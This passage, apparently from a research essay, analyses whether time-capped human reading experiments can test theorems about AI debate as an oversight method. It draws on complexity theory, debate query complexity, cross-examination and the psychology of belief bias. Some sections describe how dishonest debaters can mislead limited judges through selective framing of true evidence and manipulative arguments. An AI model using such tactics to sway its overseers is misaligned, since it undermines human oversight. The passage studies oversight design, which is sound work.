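The judges in the reading experiments had no answer key either, so the questions were hard for them to answer in 90 seconds. The table argument shows only that we cannot describe this difficulty in terms of polynomial time.

### The careful clerk

The best argument for the cap starts with how people compute. In 1936, when a "computer" was still a person who did calculations, Alan Turing analysed how such a person works with pencil and paper. The person looks at a few symbols at a time, is in one of a finite number of states of mind, writes or erases a symbol and moves on. Turing designed his abstract machine to take the same steps. The Church–Turing thesis rests on this analysis. *Logic and Complexity in Cognitive Science* states the thesis as the claim that all computation, in the intuitive sense of a mechanical procedure, is formally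 equivalent to computation by a Turing machine.

Each step of a Turing machine is simple enough for a person to perform, so a careful clerk with unlimited paper and time can carry out any algorithm. If the clerk has enough paper, finishing a computation depends only on time. If each step takes one second, a 90-second cap allows 90 steps. Limiting the clerk's seconds is therefore the same as limiting steps, the measure of time used in complexity theory.

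This is a good argument for limiting time rather than, say, the judge's education, but not for using the same limit for every text. To turn the clerk into a polynomial-time judge, an experimenter would have to choose a rule, such as one second per word or one second per pair of words, and apply it to texts of different lengths. The argument also depends on the clerk knowing which procedure to follow and making no mistakes. Parrish and colleagues' judges had no procedure for deciding which answer a story supports. Whether people in a hurry take fewer correct steps or start taking different ones is a question for psychology.

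A defender of the cap can reply that every test of a claim about growth happens at finite sizes. Szymanik and Verbrugge (2018), in *Tractability and the computational mind*, make a similar reply to critics who think complexity theory has little to offer the study of minds. The critics point out that people deal with small inputs, such as an 18-symbol formula in a logic exam, while the theory is about inputs that grow without limit. Szymanik and Verbrugge compare unbounded input size to the point masses of Newtonian physics, an idealisation that makes analysis possible whether or not it is true. They add that any fixed bound would be arbitrary. People in experiments also usually don't know how large a problem they will face, so they often seem to develop strategies that would work for any size.

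I think that is right, but it defends testing at several finite sizes, and the reading experiments used roughly one.

If doubling the input doubles a program's running time, that is evidence of linear growth. If the time quadruples, growth is probably quadratic. A single measurement, such as the 5,000-word row of the table, is consistent with any growth rate.

Szymanik and Verbrugge give an example of a successful experiment on complexity that used tiny inputs. In 1961, Roger Shepard and colleagues taught people six types of concept, each defined by three yes-or-no features. In 2000, Jacob Feldman measured each type by the length of the shortest logical formula that defines it. The lengths were 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10, and Shepard's learners had made the fewest errors on the type with length 1 and the most on the type with length 10. Feldman then tested 76 further concepts with three or four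 features, and formula length accounted for half of the variation in difficulty. As Szymanik and Verbrugge acknowledge, this work does not directly concern the border between tractable and intractable problems, but it does test a prediction about complexity, because the concepts ranged from simple to complicated. An experiment on growth would have to vary the length of the text, whereas Parrish and colleagues varied the time limit, from 60 seconds to five minutes, with texts of about the same length.

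### Questions the judge could answer alone

Even if an experimenter scaled the time limit with the length of the text, the task would still be a problem, because a person with unlimited time can read the story and answer the question. The experimenters could score the judges only because other people had already done so.

Theorem 1 is interesting because it shows how much more a judge can do with debaters than alone. In the prime debate, this advantage grows exponentially with the number of digits, whereas the time needed to read a story grows roughly in proportion to its length. At 400 words a minute, a 5,000-word story takes twelve and a half minutes to read, and a perfect debate would have saved the judge eleven of them, reducing the time by a factor of about eight. That is useful, but the experiment does not come close to testing a judge on problems beyond P, because reading the whole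 story without debaters is quick and remains feasible for longer texts.

An experiment needs questions with known answers, but a computer can supply them. It can count primes or solve a large two-player puzzle, and a person could then judge a debate about a result they could not check alone. The experimenters chose questions about stories for practical reasons, and they could have chosen questions beyond the judge's own abilities.

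The experiments still provide some evidence despite this objection. If debaters cannot help with a question that the judge could settle in a quarter of an hour, there is at least some reason to doubt that they will help with harder ones. But the objection suggests looking for a theorem whose verifier, like the judges, could settle the question itself if it had more time.

### Delegation of computation

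Complexity theorists separately study verifiers that could do the whole computation themselves, but more slowly than they can check it. For example, a weak device such as a sensor might send a computation to a powerful but untrusted machine, then check the answer with much less work than repeating the computation. If the problem is in P and the verifier may use any polynomial amount of time, it can ignore the prover and compute the answer itself. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a paper first presented in 2008, therefore requires verification to be considerably faster than computation.

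Goldwasser and colleagues also require the honest prover to be efficient. In earlier interactive proofs, including Shamir's, the honest prover needed more than polynomial time even for quite easy problems. Theorists had named the unlimited prover Merlin, so they call theirs a "muggle", J. K. Rowling's word for a person without magical powers. A dishonest prover may still have unlimited computing power. A false claim survives one run of the protocol with probability at most one half, so ten independent runs reduce the risk to at most about one in a thousand.

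The verifier's running time depends on the depth of the computation, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another. Adding up a million numbers takes almost a million additions, but a team that adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, finishes in 20 rounds. For a computation of size s and depth d on an input of length n, the verifier's time is n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log s. If the depth is at most a power of log n, the verifier's time is n multiplied by a power of log n, and the prover's time is polynomial in n.

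As a rough illustration, suppose that computing an answer takes n² steps and checking it takes n log₂ n, ignoring the constants and higher powers that a real protocol would involve. At n = 5,000, computing the answer takes 25 million steps and checking it takes about 61,000, or about 400 times fewer. At n = 500,000, checking takes about 26,000 times fewer steps than computing.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum introduced competing provers into this setting. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), a client sends the same computation to several servers and is guaranteed to determine the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest. When two servers disagree, the client repeatedly halves the disputed stretch, much as in the midpoint game, until it finds the first step where their runs differ. It then checks that one step. A run of a billion steps takes about 30 halvings. To keep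 messages short, each server sends a fingerprint of its machine's memory, computed so that nobody can feasibly find two memories with the same fingerprint. The time to settle a dispute grows with the logarithm of the number of steps plus the logarithm of the amount of memory.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's protocol works for any efficiently computable function, whatever its depth. They also built a prototype for Windows programs, called Quin, ran it on cloud servers and found it efficient for both client and servers. Kol and Raz (2014) independently reached a result close to one of theirs, and were also motivated by handing a computation to competing clouds.

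| Setting | Questions covered | Verifier's time | Honest prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 of Irving and colleagues | All of PSPACE | Polynomial in n | No limit |
| Shallow computations in Goldwasser and colleagues | A part of P | n times a power of log n | Polynomial in n |
| *Refereed delegation of computation* | Any efficiently computable function | Logarithmic in steps and memory, once the client has the input | Enough to run the computation and fingerprint it |

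The reading experiments resemble refereed delegation. The judge could have done the work alone but had too little time. The writers were ordinary people who had read the story and needed no superhuman ability. The experimenters always assigned one writer to the right answer, so one party was always honest, as Canetti, Riva and Rothblum require.

The resemblance fails for tasks that are mostly reading. The verifier in *Delegating Computation* normally reads the whole input, which is why its running time depends on n, the input's length. Reading a text once and answering a question about it already takes time roughly proportional to n without help, so the theorem saves no time there. Goldwasser and colleagues can remove the factor n only if the verifier can look up values in a special algebraic encoding of the entire input, and no such encoding is available for what a short story implies about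 its hero.

The single-turn format also left out the step-by-step narrowing of disagreement that refereed delegation depends on, because the writers could not answer each other. An honest writer could still point directly to the decisive passage, if there was one, and the benefit of the snippets suggests that this often helped. But the client in refereed delegation finally checks one step of a machine against fixed rules, and there are no such rules for questions like whether a pilot's surprise at being famous counts as humility.

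Later work on delegation comes somewhat closer to such cases. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), a learner assesses the quality of AI models with help from two competing provers, one of them honest. The provers' advantage may be more computing power, access to the true answers or knowledge of the models. The writers' advantage over the judges similarly came from having read the story rather than from greater computing power. All these results still concern how resource use grows with problem size, so a single 90-second cap cannot test them or Theorem 1.

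### Are people polynomial-time algorithms?

Comparing a human judge to H assumes that a person can be described as a polynomial-time algorithm. Some cognitive scientists hold a similar view for reasons unrelated to debate. Van Rooij's doctoral dissertation, *Tractable cognition* (2003), calls the general idea the tractable cognition thesis. It holds that minds are physical systems with limited space and time, so a function can describe what a mind does only if such a system could feasibly compute it. The usual precise version is the P-cognition thesis, which holds that polynomial-time computability constrains human cognitive capacities. Szymanik and Verbrugge credit it to Marcello Frixione's 2001 work.

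There are apparent counterexamples. Interpreting some constructions in natural language, testing whether a logical formula can be true, and certain forms of visual search are all NP-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems in NP. People still manage many instances of each. These examples suggest that the length of the input is a poor guide to what people find feasible. They do not show that people can solve every instance, and the formal descriptions may include cases that no human could handle.

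Van Rooij's dissertation therefore proposes a different boundary, for which Szymanik and Verbrugge cite her later paper from 2008. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the time needed to solve it grows explosively only with some parameter k that is separate from the input length n. Checking whether a formula of length n with k different variables can be true takes about n × 2ᵏ steps. With three variables, a formula of 1,000 symbols needs about 8,000 steps, which a patient person could do on paper. With 20 variables, a formula of the same length needs about a billion. Van Rooij's thesis is that people can handle such problems when the parameter is small in practice. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) cautions that calling these problems efficiently solvable takes judgement, although most known algorithms of this kind remain effective when the parameter is guaranteed to be small.

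Van Rooij's argument casts doubt on debate limits based on words per minute. The verdict on a 1,000-word transcript might depend on three yes-or-no assumptions, which can combine in eight ways, or on 20 that all interact, which can combine in about a million. Both transcripts take the same time to read, but only the first is easy to judge. If van Rooij is right, a good debate protocol should require the judge to consider only a few things together, even if the debate is long.

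The P-cognition thesis is a claim about what people cannot do, but the theorem also needs a judge who can carry out the right polynomial-time check without error. The careful clerk can do this in principle, given paper, instructions and time. Neither argument relies on a timer, and a 90-second cap does not change whether people are polynomial-time reasoners.

Debate theorists have largely avoided the issue by treating human judgement as an oracle. Li and colleagues, for example, count their protocol's queries to the oracle and make no claim about how a person reaches an answer. This assumes less than the P-cognition thesis, but it still requires people to give definite answers.

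A fixed time limit fits this model much better if it applies to each small question and the number of questions can grow. Irving and colleagues imagine a similar limit, in which the judge of a 100-statement debate can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. Debates before such a judge can still solve any problem in PSPACE, as long as each statement has polynomial size, though they warn that people who judge this way may be weaker or make more errors. The debate contains 98 sets of three consecutive statements, so checking them all at 90 seconds each would take almost two and a half hours, and a debate twice as long would take about twice that. Parrish and colleagues instead gave their judges 90 seconds for the story and the debate together.

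## Does a reading limit restrict access to the text or the judge's reasoning?

In the single-turn experiment, judges had 90 seconds for both reading and thinking, so a judge who stopped to weigh an argument had less time for the story. The limit could have restricted how much of the text judges saw, how well they reasoned about it, or both. Complexity theorists measure these separately. A verifier's running time includes all its work, while its number of queries counts only how often it reads from the input and the transcript.

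### How much of a story fits into 90 seconds

The 400 words a minute used so far is generous, because Liu and colleagues chose it as a cut-off for people who read too fast. In *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), Brysbaert combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English fiction at 260 words a minute on average, with most between 200 and 320. At the average speed, a judge reads 390 words in 90 seconds, about a thirteenth of a 5,000-word story, and would need a little over 19 minutes to read it all. In the same 90 seconds, a judge reads 300 words at 200 words a minute and 480 at 320.

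Judges could also skim. The reading researcher Carver, whose work Brysbaert reviews, put skimming for ideas at 450 words a minute and scanning for a particular word at 650. Even scanning covers only 975 words in 90 seconds, less than a fifth of the story. The browser's search function was faster, but it finds only the words a judge thinks to type. Parrish and colleagues included some attention checks that judges could answer by searching for a quotation.

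All these figures assume that the judge spends the full 90 seconds on the story and none on the debate.

The cap therefore sharply limited the judges' access to the text, whether or not it also limited their reasoning. The judge in Theorem 1 has no such limit on access. A person who sees a thirteenth of a story is more like a verifier that can make only a few queries.

### Debate Query Complexity

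In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced Debate Query Complexity (DQC), the smallest number of bits a verifier must read to decide a debate correctly.

The provers debate the value of f(x), where f is a function that maps an n-bit input x to 0 or 1. Prover 0 argues that f(x) = 0, and Prover 1 argues that f(x) = 1. They take turns writing one bit each for k rounds. The verifier knows f but has to look up the bits of x and of the transcript one at a time. It can choose each bit to read based on the bits it has already read, and it gives its verdict after at most ℓ queries.

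This is a (k, ℓ)-debate for f if the honest prover can always force the right verdict. With α for Prover 0's bits, β for Prover 1's and M for the verifier, the condition for an input whose answer is 1 is:

∀α₁ ∃β₁ … ∀αₖ ∃βₖ. M(x, α, β) = 1

For an input whose answer is 0, the quantifiers swap and M must output 0. DQC(f) is the smallest ℓ for which such a debate exists, with no limit on k.

DQC uses the same alternating quantifiers as Theorem 1 but limits the judge differently. The judge H has a limited number of steps and may read anything it has time for, whereas DQC limits how many times the verifier may look at the input or transcript, but not how long it computes after each look. The formal definition counts looks at the input and looks at the transcript equally. In the comparison with human readers, the story is part of the input, so looks at the story also count toward the limit.

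### Cross-examination

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the number of queries low through cross-examination, in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single mistake. They trace the technique to *Writeup*, a 2020 progress report on debate by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, which credits the idea to a conversation with Chelsea Voss. In the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had defined cross-examination more broadly, so that participants can also question independent copies of each debater. These copies cannot communicate, so they have trouble keeping a lie consistent.

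The 2026 version works on circuits, which are networks of gates that each take two bits and output a single bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Suppose everyone knows a circuit for f, and Alice, as Prover 0, claims that the circuit outputs 0.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate. He looks for a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs, or points to the output gate if Alice has written 1 there.
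3. The verifier reads the number of Bob's gate, then Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. If an input to the gate is a bit of x, the verifier looks it up in x.
4. Bob wins if the gate's value is wrong for its inputs, or if it is the output gate and its value is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the true output is 0, Alice can write down the correct values, and Bob has no error to point to. If the true output is 1, a record without contradictions would be the correct computation and end in 1, so any record that ends in 0 must have at least one gate that contradicts its own inputs, and Bob wins by finding it.

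In a circuit with s gates, the verifier reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate Bob has named and three more to check it, so DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3. With 1,024 gates, numbered from 0 to 1,023, Bob's number has ten bits. Suppose he writes 1010111100, which is 700 in binary. Gate 700 is an AND gate that takes its inputs from gates 412 and 655. Alice has written 1 for gate 412, 0 for gate 655 and 1 for gate 700. The AND of 1 and 0 is 0, so she loses. The verifier has made 13 queries, and a circuit twice as large would need 14.

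Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a method that doesn't need a full record. The debaters start at the output gate and take turns choosing which input to follow, until they reach a bit of x. The verifier reads all their choices and then that bit, so the number of queries is at most the circuit's depth plus one. That is few queries for a shallow circuit, but a circuit with n² gates can have depth n. For a million-bit input, this method could take about a million queries, whereas cross-examination takes 43.

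### Why a fixed number of queries has a ceiling

A verifier with three queries always makes its first query at the same place. The bit it reads there determines which of two places it queries second, and the first two bits determine which of four places it queries third. Across all possible debates, it can read at most seven places. With ℓ queries the limit is 2^ℓ − 1 places, or 8,191 for 13 queries.

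Suppose the answer depends on every bit of the input, but the verifier never reads one of those bits. Then there are two inputs that differ only in that bit, one with the answer 0 and one with the answer 1. If Prover 0 plays its winning strategy for the first input and Prover 1 plays its winning strategy for the second, they produce one transcript that fits either input. The verifier reads the same bits in both cases, so it gives the same verdict, which is wrong for one of the inputs. The verifier must therefore be able to reach all n bits, which takes more than log n queries.

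Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a verifier that chooses at random where to read, with an error rate of at most one third, still needs at least log n − 3 queries when looks at the question count as well as looks at the debate. Earlier results count only looks at the debate. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) showed that a verifier that flips about log n coins can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE while reading only a constant number of bits of the debate. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* later made such debates much shorter. The reading experiments resemble the case where looks at the question count, because the story was what took so long to read.

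The largest circuit a judge can handle grows so fast with the number of queries that a fixed limit on reading is less of a problem than a fixed limit on running time. A judge who reads one bit per second can make 90 queries in 90 seconds, enough to cross-examine a circuit with 2⁸⁷ gates, or about 10²⁶. Larger problems exist in theory, but no debater could write out the record for them.

### What logarithmic queries can decide

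The debaters can also apply cross-examination to the judge's own reasoning. Suppose Alice and Bob have finished an ordinary debate before H, the polynomial-time judge of Theorem 1. Instead of H reading the transcript, Alice writes out each gate of the computation H would perform on it. Bob checks her work and points to one gate, which a much weaker judge then verifies. If H's computation takes nᶜ gates, this judge needs c log n + 3 queries and one elementary step of logic.

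This is half of the main theorem in *Debate is efficient with your time*:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

O(log n) means at most some constant multiple of log n. The "/poly" means that the algorithm gets an advice string of polynomial length that depends on the length of the input but not on the input itself. All 1,000-bit questions come with the same advice, and nobody needs to know how to compute it.

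The theorem needs advice because DQC treats every input length separately, so the verifier for 1,000 bits may be unrelated to the one for 1,001. For the other half of the proof, suppose a verifier makes a·log n queries, for a constant a. Across all possible answers, it can reach fewer than nᵃ places, so the advice can be a polynomial-size table listing its next query after each series of answers and its final verdict. The debaters can skip any round that the verifier never reads, which makes the debate short enough for an ordinary polynomial-time judge.

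### Are 20 queries enough for a million bits?

The number of queries in cross-examination depends on the size of the circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits requires "only around 20 queries", regardless of the problem's computational complexity. That figure is the base-2 logarithm of a million, which is the lower bound for a function that depends on every bit. The table gives the number of queries cross-examination uses for n = 1,000,000, and the time Alice would need to write her record at a billion gates per second.

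| Size of the circuit | Gates | Queries | Time to write the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10⁶ | 23 | A thousandth of a second |
| n² | 10¹² | 43 | 17 minutes |
| n³ | 10¹⁸ | 63 | 32 years |

"Around 20" is therefore right only for circuits with about as many gates as the input has bits. "Regardless of the computational complexity" is too strong even for problems in PSPACE/poly, because the constant in O(log n) grows with the exponent of the polynomial. Still, 43 is tiny compared with a million, and fewer queries may be enough. Proving that some problem in NP needs at least log n + 6 queries, or 26 for a million bits, would also prove that it needs circuits of at least 8n gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the best such bound known for an explicit problem at about 5n. So the claim of 20 is unproven for harder problems, but it would be very difficult to refute.

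Reducing the judge's work adds to the debater's. DQC does not include the length of the transcript, and for a circuit of n² gates, Alice has to write a trillion values so that the judge can read only 43 bits.

It is also unclear how much human time 43 queries represent. Forty of them only read the gate's number, which a person takes in at a glance, like a page number. The other three read the values to check. In a debate about ordinary text, checking might mean judging a paragraph, which could take seconds or an hour. A count of bits therefore greatly overstates the time a human judge needs to find the right passage, and may understate the time needed to judge it.

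The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues counts the verifier's time separately from the number of human judgements. It gives a protocol for a computation of T steps that consults human judgement on questions of length l. The verifier's time grows with l log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. The 2026 paper lists the effect of human judgements on the query budget as an open problem.

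### Finding one passage in a story

Some questions about a story allow the same saving. For example, the question might be how many times a telephone rings in a 5,120-word story divided into 128 segments of 40 words. The true answer is eight, but Alice claims nine. As in the prime debate, she must say how many rings fall in each half, and Bob disputes the half where her count is too high.

The disputed range might shrink from segments 1–128 to 65–128, then to 65–96, 81–96, 81–88, 85–88, 87–88 and finally 87. After seven halvings, Alice has to claim that a telephone rings in segment 87. The judge reads that segment's 40 words and finds no telephone.

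Reading one segment takes about nine seconds at 260 words a minute. If each of the seven sums takes five seconds, the judge finishes in about 45 seconds, while reading the whole story would take almost 20 minutes. In this example, a 90-second cap would stop the judge from answering alone but leave plenty of time to judge the debate correctly. A story twice as long would need only one more halving.

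Cross-examination would replace the seven exchanges with one. Alice writes down her count for every segment and a running total, and Bob names segment 87. The judge checks that the running total rises there by Alice's count for that segment, then reads the segment. Bob gives the same information in both methods. If 1 means he chose the later half and 0 the earlier, his seven choices were 1010110, which is binary for 86, the number of segments before the disputed one.

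### Questions without an agreed decomposition

The telephone question works because everyone accepts that the count for the whole story is the sum of the counts for its parts. Li and colleagues' protocol explicitly requires a simple rule, agreed at the start, that combines correct answers to a question's parts into the correct answer to the whole question. The rule might be to add the answers, to require that all of them be true, or to take a majority vote.

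There was no such rule for the question of what showed the space pilot Si's humility. The writer for the right answer quoted Si's surprise when a woman in the bar recognised him. The writer for the wrong one quoted his preference for something "more tangible" than a gold watch. Both quotations are in the story, so a judge who checked them would find no error. The writers disagreed about which passage was better evidence of humility, and dividing the story into smaller segments would not settle that.

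Irving and colleagues noticed this difficulty in 2018 and suggested that a debater could summarise all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. They write that this works perfectly when a simple operation such as addition can combine the considerations, but they are not sure that it works in general.

Agreeing on a rule would not always help either. Li and colleagues consider a rule that counts a claim as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. If Alice says that two thirds of them do when at most half do, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking a random paper from those she counts as support. If she claims only 50 out of 99, one error can change the result, and Bob may have to check all 50 papers to find it. Their protocol therefore lets Bob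 win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

The same would happen if the judges agreed to call Si humble when he acts humbly in most of 24 scenes. A claim of 20 humble scenes would still leave a majority if the judges rejected a few, but a claim of 13 would fail if they rejected even one, and reasonable readers could easily disagree about one scene.

### Snippets as trusted pointers

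The snippets in the single-turn experiment worked partly like Bob's pointer, because clicking one took the judge to its place in the story. Writers selected snippets by marking text in the story, so they couldn't make up a quotation. Irving and colleagues had argued that debate needs evidence of this kind, and that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin flip if the coin stays hidden.

The snippets may therefore have served as trusted pointers, which would explain why they helped judges while the arguments did not. On this view, judges mainly needed to know where to look and could then draw their own conclusions. Parrish and colleagues neither claim nor tested this interpretation. It fits the pilot, though, where the appendix reports that extra time helped most when judges had only the story and had to find the relevant passage themselves. But judges also tended to favour the side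 with more snippets, so they may partly have been counting evidence instead of reading it.

Irving and colleagues' 2018 experiment gives clearer evidence about access, because the judge's reasoning stayed the same throughout. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six bright pixels. When it saw six random ones, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debates, one program argued for the right digit and another for a wrong one, taking turns to reveal six pixels in total. On 88.9% of the images, the honest program won against all nine wrong digits, each argued in a separate game. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The improvement came from showing the judge more informative pixels.

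Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only bright pixels. To prove that a digit is not an 8, a debater would want to show a dark pixel where an 8 has a line. Snippets have the same weakness. Even a quotation that shows Si being modest once can't show that he never boasted. In the telephone debate, by contrast, Alice can claim that a range contains no rings, and Bob can refute her by pointing to one.

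The snippets also differ from Bob's pointer because they do not identify an error. Each writer chose passages that favoured one answer, and neither could point out what the other had left out. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that human overseers are limited by how others frame truthful evidence as well as by their own computation. A debater can usually choose among several true statements for their effect on the judge. In the query model, this choice does not make the verdict wrong, because the verifier's fixed rule is correct whatever the debaters show. A person who sees 390 words of a story has no such rule and depends heavily on who picked them.

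### A judge who follows a few statements at a time

Irving and colleagues describe a "windowed" judge, who can read every statement in the debate but can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. This limit restricts the judge's reasoning rather than access to the text.

Their example of a hard-to-follow debate concerns a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1,729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute to one short inference, such as whether a certain object is unique, given three statements about it that both sides accept. The judge may not know what the words mean but can still see that the conclusion follows. Alice cannot keep moving her objection, because she has committed to the location of the first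 mistake.

The telephone debate suits such a judge well because each split involves only three numbers, which the judge can forget once Bob has chosen a half. The question about Si does not suit this judge, who has to keep a scene in a bar and a scene at a banquet in mind at once to compare them. Unlimited reading time would not solve this problem.

Irving and colleagues expect their proof example to make readers uneasy. They ask whether people are good at checking logical statements that contain words they do not understand, and whether a debater could slip in a flawed step that looks valid.

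## Does a hurried reader behave like a correct algorithm with fewer steps?

Irving and colleagues describe the judge in debate theory as "limited but free of error". A machine can easily be both. To test whether 1,001 is prime, a program can divide it by each of the eleven primes up to 31. If someone stops the program after it has tried 2, 3 and 5, it can report that it has found no factor and has eight primes left to try. The judges in the single-turn reading experiment had to choose an answer whether or not they had finished, and the answer people choose before finishing depends on how they decide with incomplete evidence.

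### Adding up noisy evidence

The simplest psychological model of such decisions is the drift diffusion model. A person choosing between two answers gathers evidence and keeps a running total, which is positive when the evidence so far favours the right answer and negative when it favours the wrong one. The drift, v, is the average change in the total per second. The noise, s, is the standard deviation of the total after one second, which measures how much the total varies by chance.

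After t seconds, the total has an average of vt and a standard deviation of s√t. The noise grows more slowly than the drift because random pushes in opposite directions partly cancel. If the person must answer at a deadline t and picks whichever side is ahead, the probability of being right is:

Φ(vt / s√t) = Φ(v√t / s)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

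Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *A diffusion model analysis of belief bias*, estimated drifts for a reasoning task that tests for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. Forty-one people each judged 192 short arguments. In one, bicycles are faster than skateboards, "delps" are slower than bicycles, and delps are faster than cars. It follows that bicycles are faster than cars, which everybody knows is false. People were right 80% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 58% when they conflicted, although they took about 1.3 seconds to respond in both cases. The estimated drift was 0.73 when the two agreed and 0.16 when they conflicted.

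The table shows the formula's results for these drifts, with s set to 1. The last row is for a person whose drift on the clashing arguments was one standard deviation (0.53) below average.

| Drift | Deadline of 1 second | Deadline of 4 seconds | Very long deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 77% | 93% | Close to 100% |
| 0.16 | 56% | 63% | Close to 100% |
| −0.37 | 36% | 23% | Close to 0% |

When the drift is positive, the hurried person resembles a correct algorithm with fewer steps. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, explain that for a fixed amount of evidence, no procedure makes fewer errors than weighing all of it and choosing the side it favours. The hurried person uses this method and errs only because there is too little time for the noise to average out.

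When a person's drift is negative, the evidence as they perceive it points to the wrong answer, so more time makes them more reliably wrong. This may be common. If drifts on the clashing arguments followed a bell curve, about 38% of Schubert and colleagues' participants had a negative drift.

Applying the model to a judge reading a story is an extrapolation. Researchers developed it for decisions that take a second or so, such as which way dots on a screen are moving, and a common rule restricts it to tasks with average response times of up to 1.5 seconds. Schubert and colleagues defend using it beyond that limit, citing researchers who call the figure arbitrary and have validated the model on slower tasks. But 90 seconds is sixty times the limit, and evidence in a story does not arrive at a steady rate. A judge may read 300 words that have no bearing on the question and then find one sentence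 that settles it. The drift also depends on the debaters, since a well-chosen quotation can raise it and a misleading one can lower it.

The formula also assumes that the judge answers exactly at the deadline, but most judges in the single-turn experiment stopped earlier. In the free-response version of the model, people answer once the total reaches a threshold, and a lower threshold gives faster but less accurate answers. Bogacz and colleagues prove that some threshold always maximises the reward earned per unit of time, which fits the experiment, where the pay gave judges an incentive to finish early. This version could also explain why workers' speed and accuracy were uncorrelated, since an accurate worker could be slow because of a high threshold or fast because of a high drift.

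### Belief bias under a deadline

The model treats the drift as constant, but dual-process theory, an influential view in the psychology of reasoning, suggests that it may change during a decision. In the traditional version, a fast, intuitive process first proposes an answer based on belief, and a slower, deliberate one may then override it. The drift on a clashing argument would start negative and later turn positive, so a deadline would tend to cut off the steps that correct the mistake.

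A 2005 experiment by Evans and Curtis-Holmes, which Irving and colleagues cite, supports this view. Participants judged syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, such as "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers". The conclusion in this example is true but does not follow from the premises. Participants who had to respond within ten seconds showed substantially more belief bias and made fewer logically correct decisions than those without the limit.

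Irving and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Evans, Handley and Bacon that did not find this effect. Its two experiments used conditional arguments, which start from a statement of the form "if p, then q". Time pressure considerably reduced the number of conclusions people drew but did not change their belief bias.

The difference may come from how long each kind of argument takes to judge. In *When fast logic meets slow belief* (Trippas, Thompson and Handley, 2016), students judged either whether a conclusion was valid or whether it was believable. For conditional arguments, both judgements took between four and just over five seconds. For simple syllogisms, judging validity took 9.7 seconds on average and judging believability took 8.2 seconds. For complex syllogisms, the averages were 11.8 and 8.3 seconds. A ten-second limit would therefore interrupt many attempts to work out a complex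 syllogism but leave most people time to decide whether they believe its conclusion. This explanation is a conjecture, because the studies used different people and materials.

Trippas and colleagues also found that logic can interfere with judgments of belief. On the simplest conditional arguments, a conflict between logic and belief lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points (from 97% to 73%) when people judged validity, and by 30 points (from 93% to 63%) when they judged believability. If people always processed belief before logic, logic should not have interfered so much. Trippas and colleagues propose instead that people process both at once, and that whichever is simpler in a given problem interferes more with the other.

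Other evidence is mixed. In *When logic and belief collide*, Stupple, Ball and colleagues (2011) sorted people by how often they gave the logical answer and found that the group with the most belief bias responded rapidly. But these people chose their own speed, so the result does not show that hurrying caused the bias. Thompson and colleagues (2018) conclude from other experiments that people can reason quickly from either validity or belief. Schubert and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Newman, Gibb and Thompson in which extra time may have led people to rely more on belief. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* (Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants were less accurate under time pressure, but the results went against theories that link time pressure to every type of causal reasoning error.

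A deadline thus seems to do the most harm when the logical answer takes longer to reach than the tempting one. Deciding which of two answers a story supports is probably one of the slower tasks, though these experiments lasted seconds and did not involve debates. Removing the time pressure would not remove the bias, since manipulative arguments still swayed the judges whom Liu and colleagues had slowed down.

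### What extra judges can repair

Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies for biased judges, including a majority vote among several people. If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, since all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441. With eleven such judges, the majority is right about 92% of the time. Complexity theorists use the same method on algorithms that err at random, repeating the run until the risk of a wrong majority is negligible.

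Independence matters greatly here. Suppose each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the questions are of two kinds. On three quarters of them, each judge is right 80% of the time. On the rest, the wrong answer is tempting, and each judge is right only 40% of the time.

| Number of judges | Majority right, all questions alike | Majority right, a quarter of questions misleading |
|---|---|---|
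| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 80.3% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 75.5% |

In the last column, adding judges raises accuracy at first because it removes noise from the easier questions. Adding more then lowers accuracy, because a large crowd gets nearly every misleading question wrong. As the number of judges keeps growing, accuracy settles at 75%, the share of questions on which the typical judge leans toward the correct answer.

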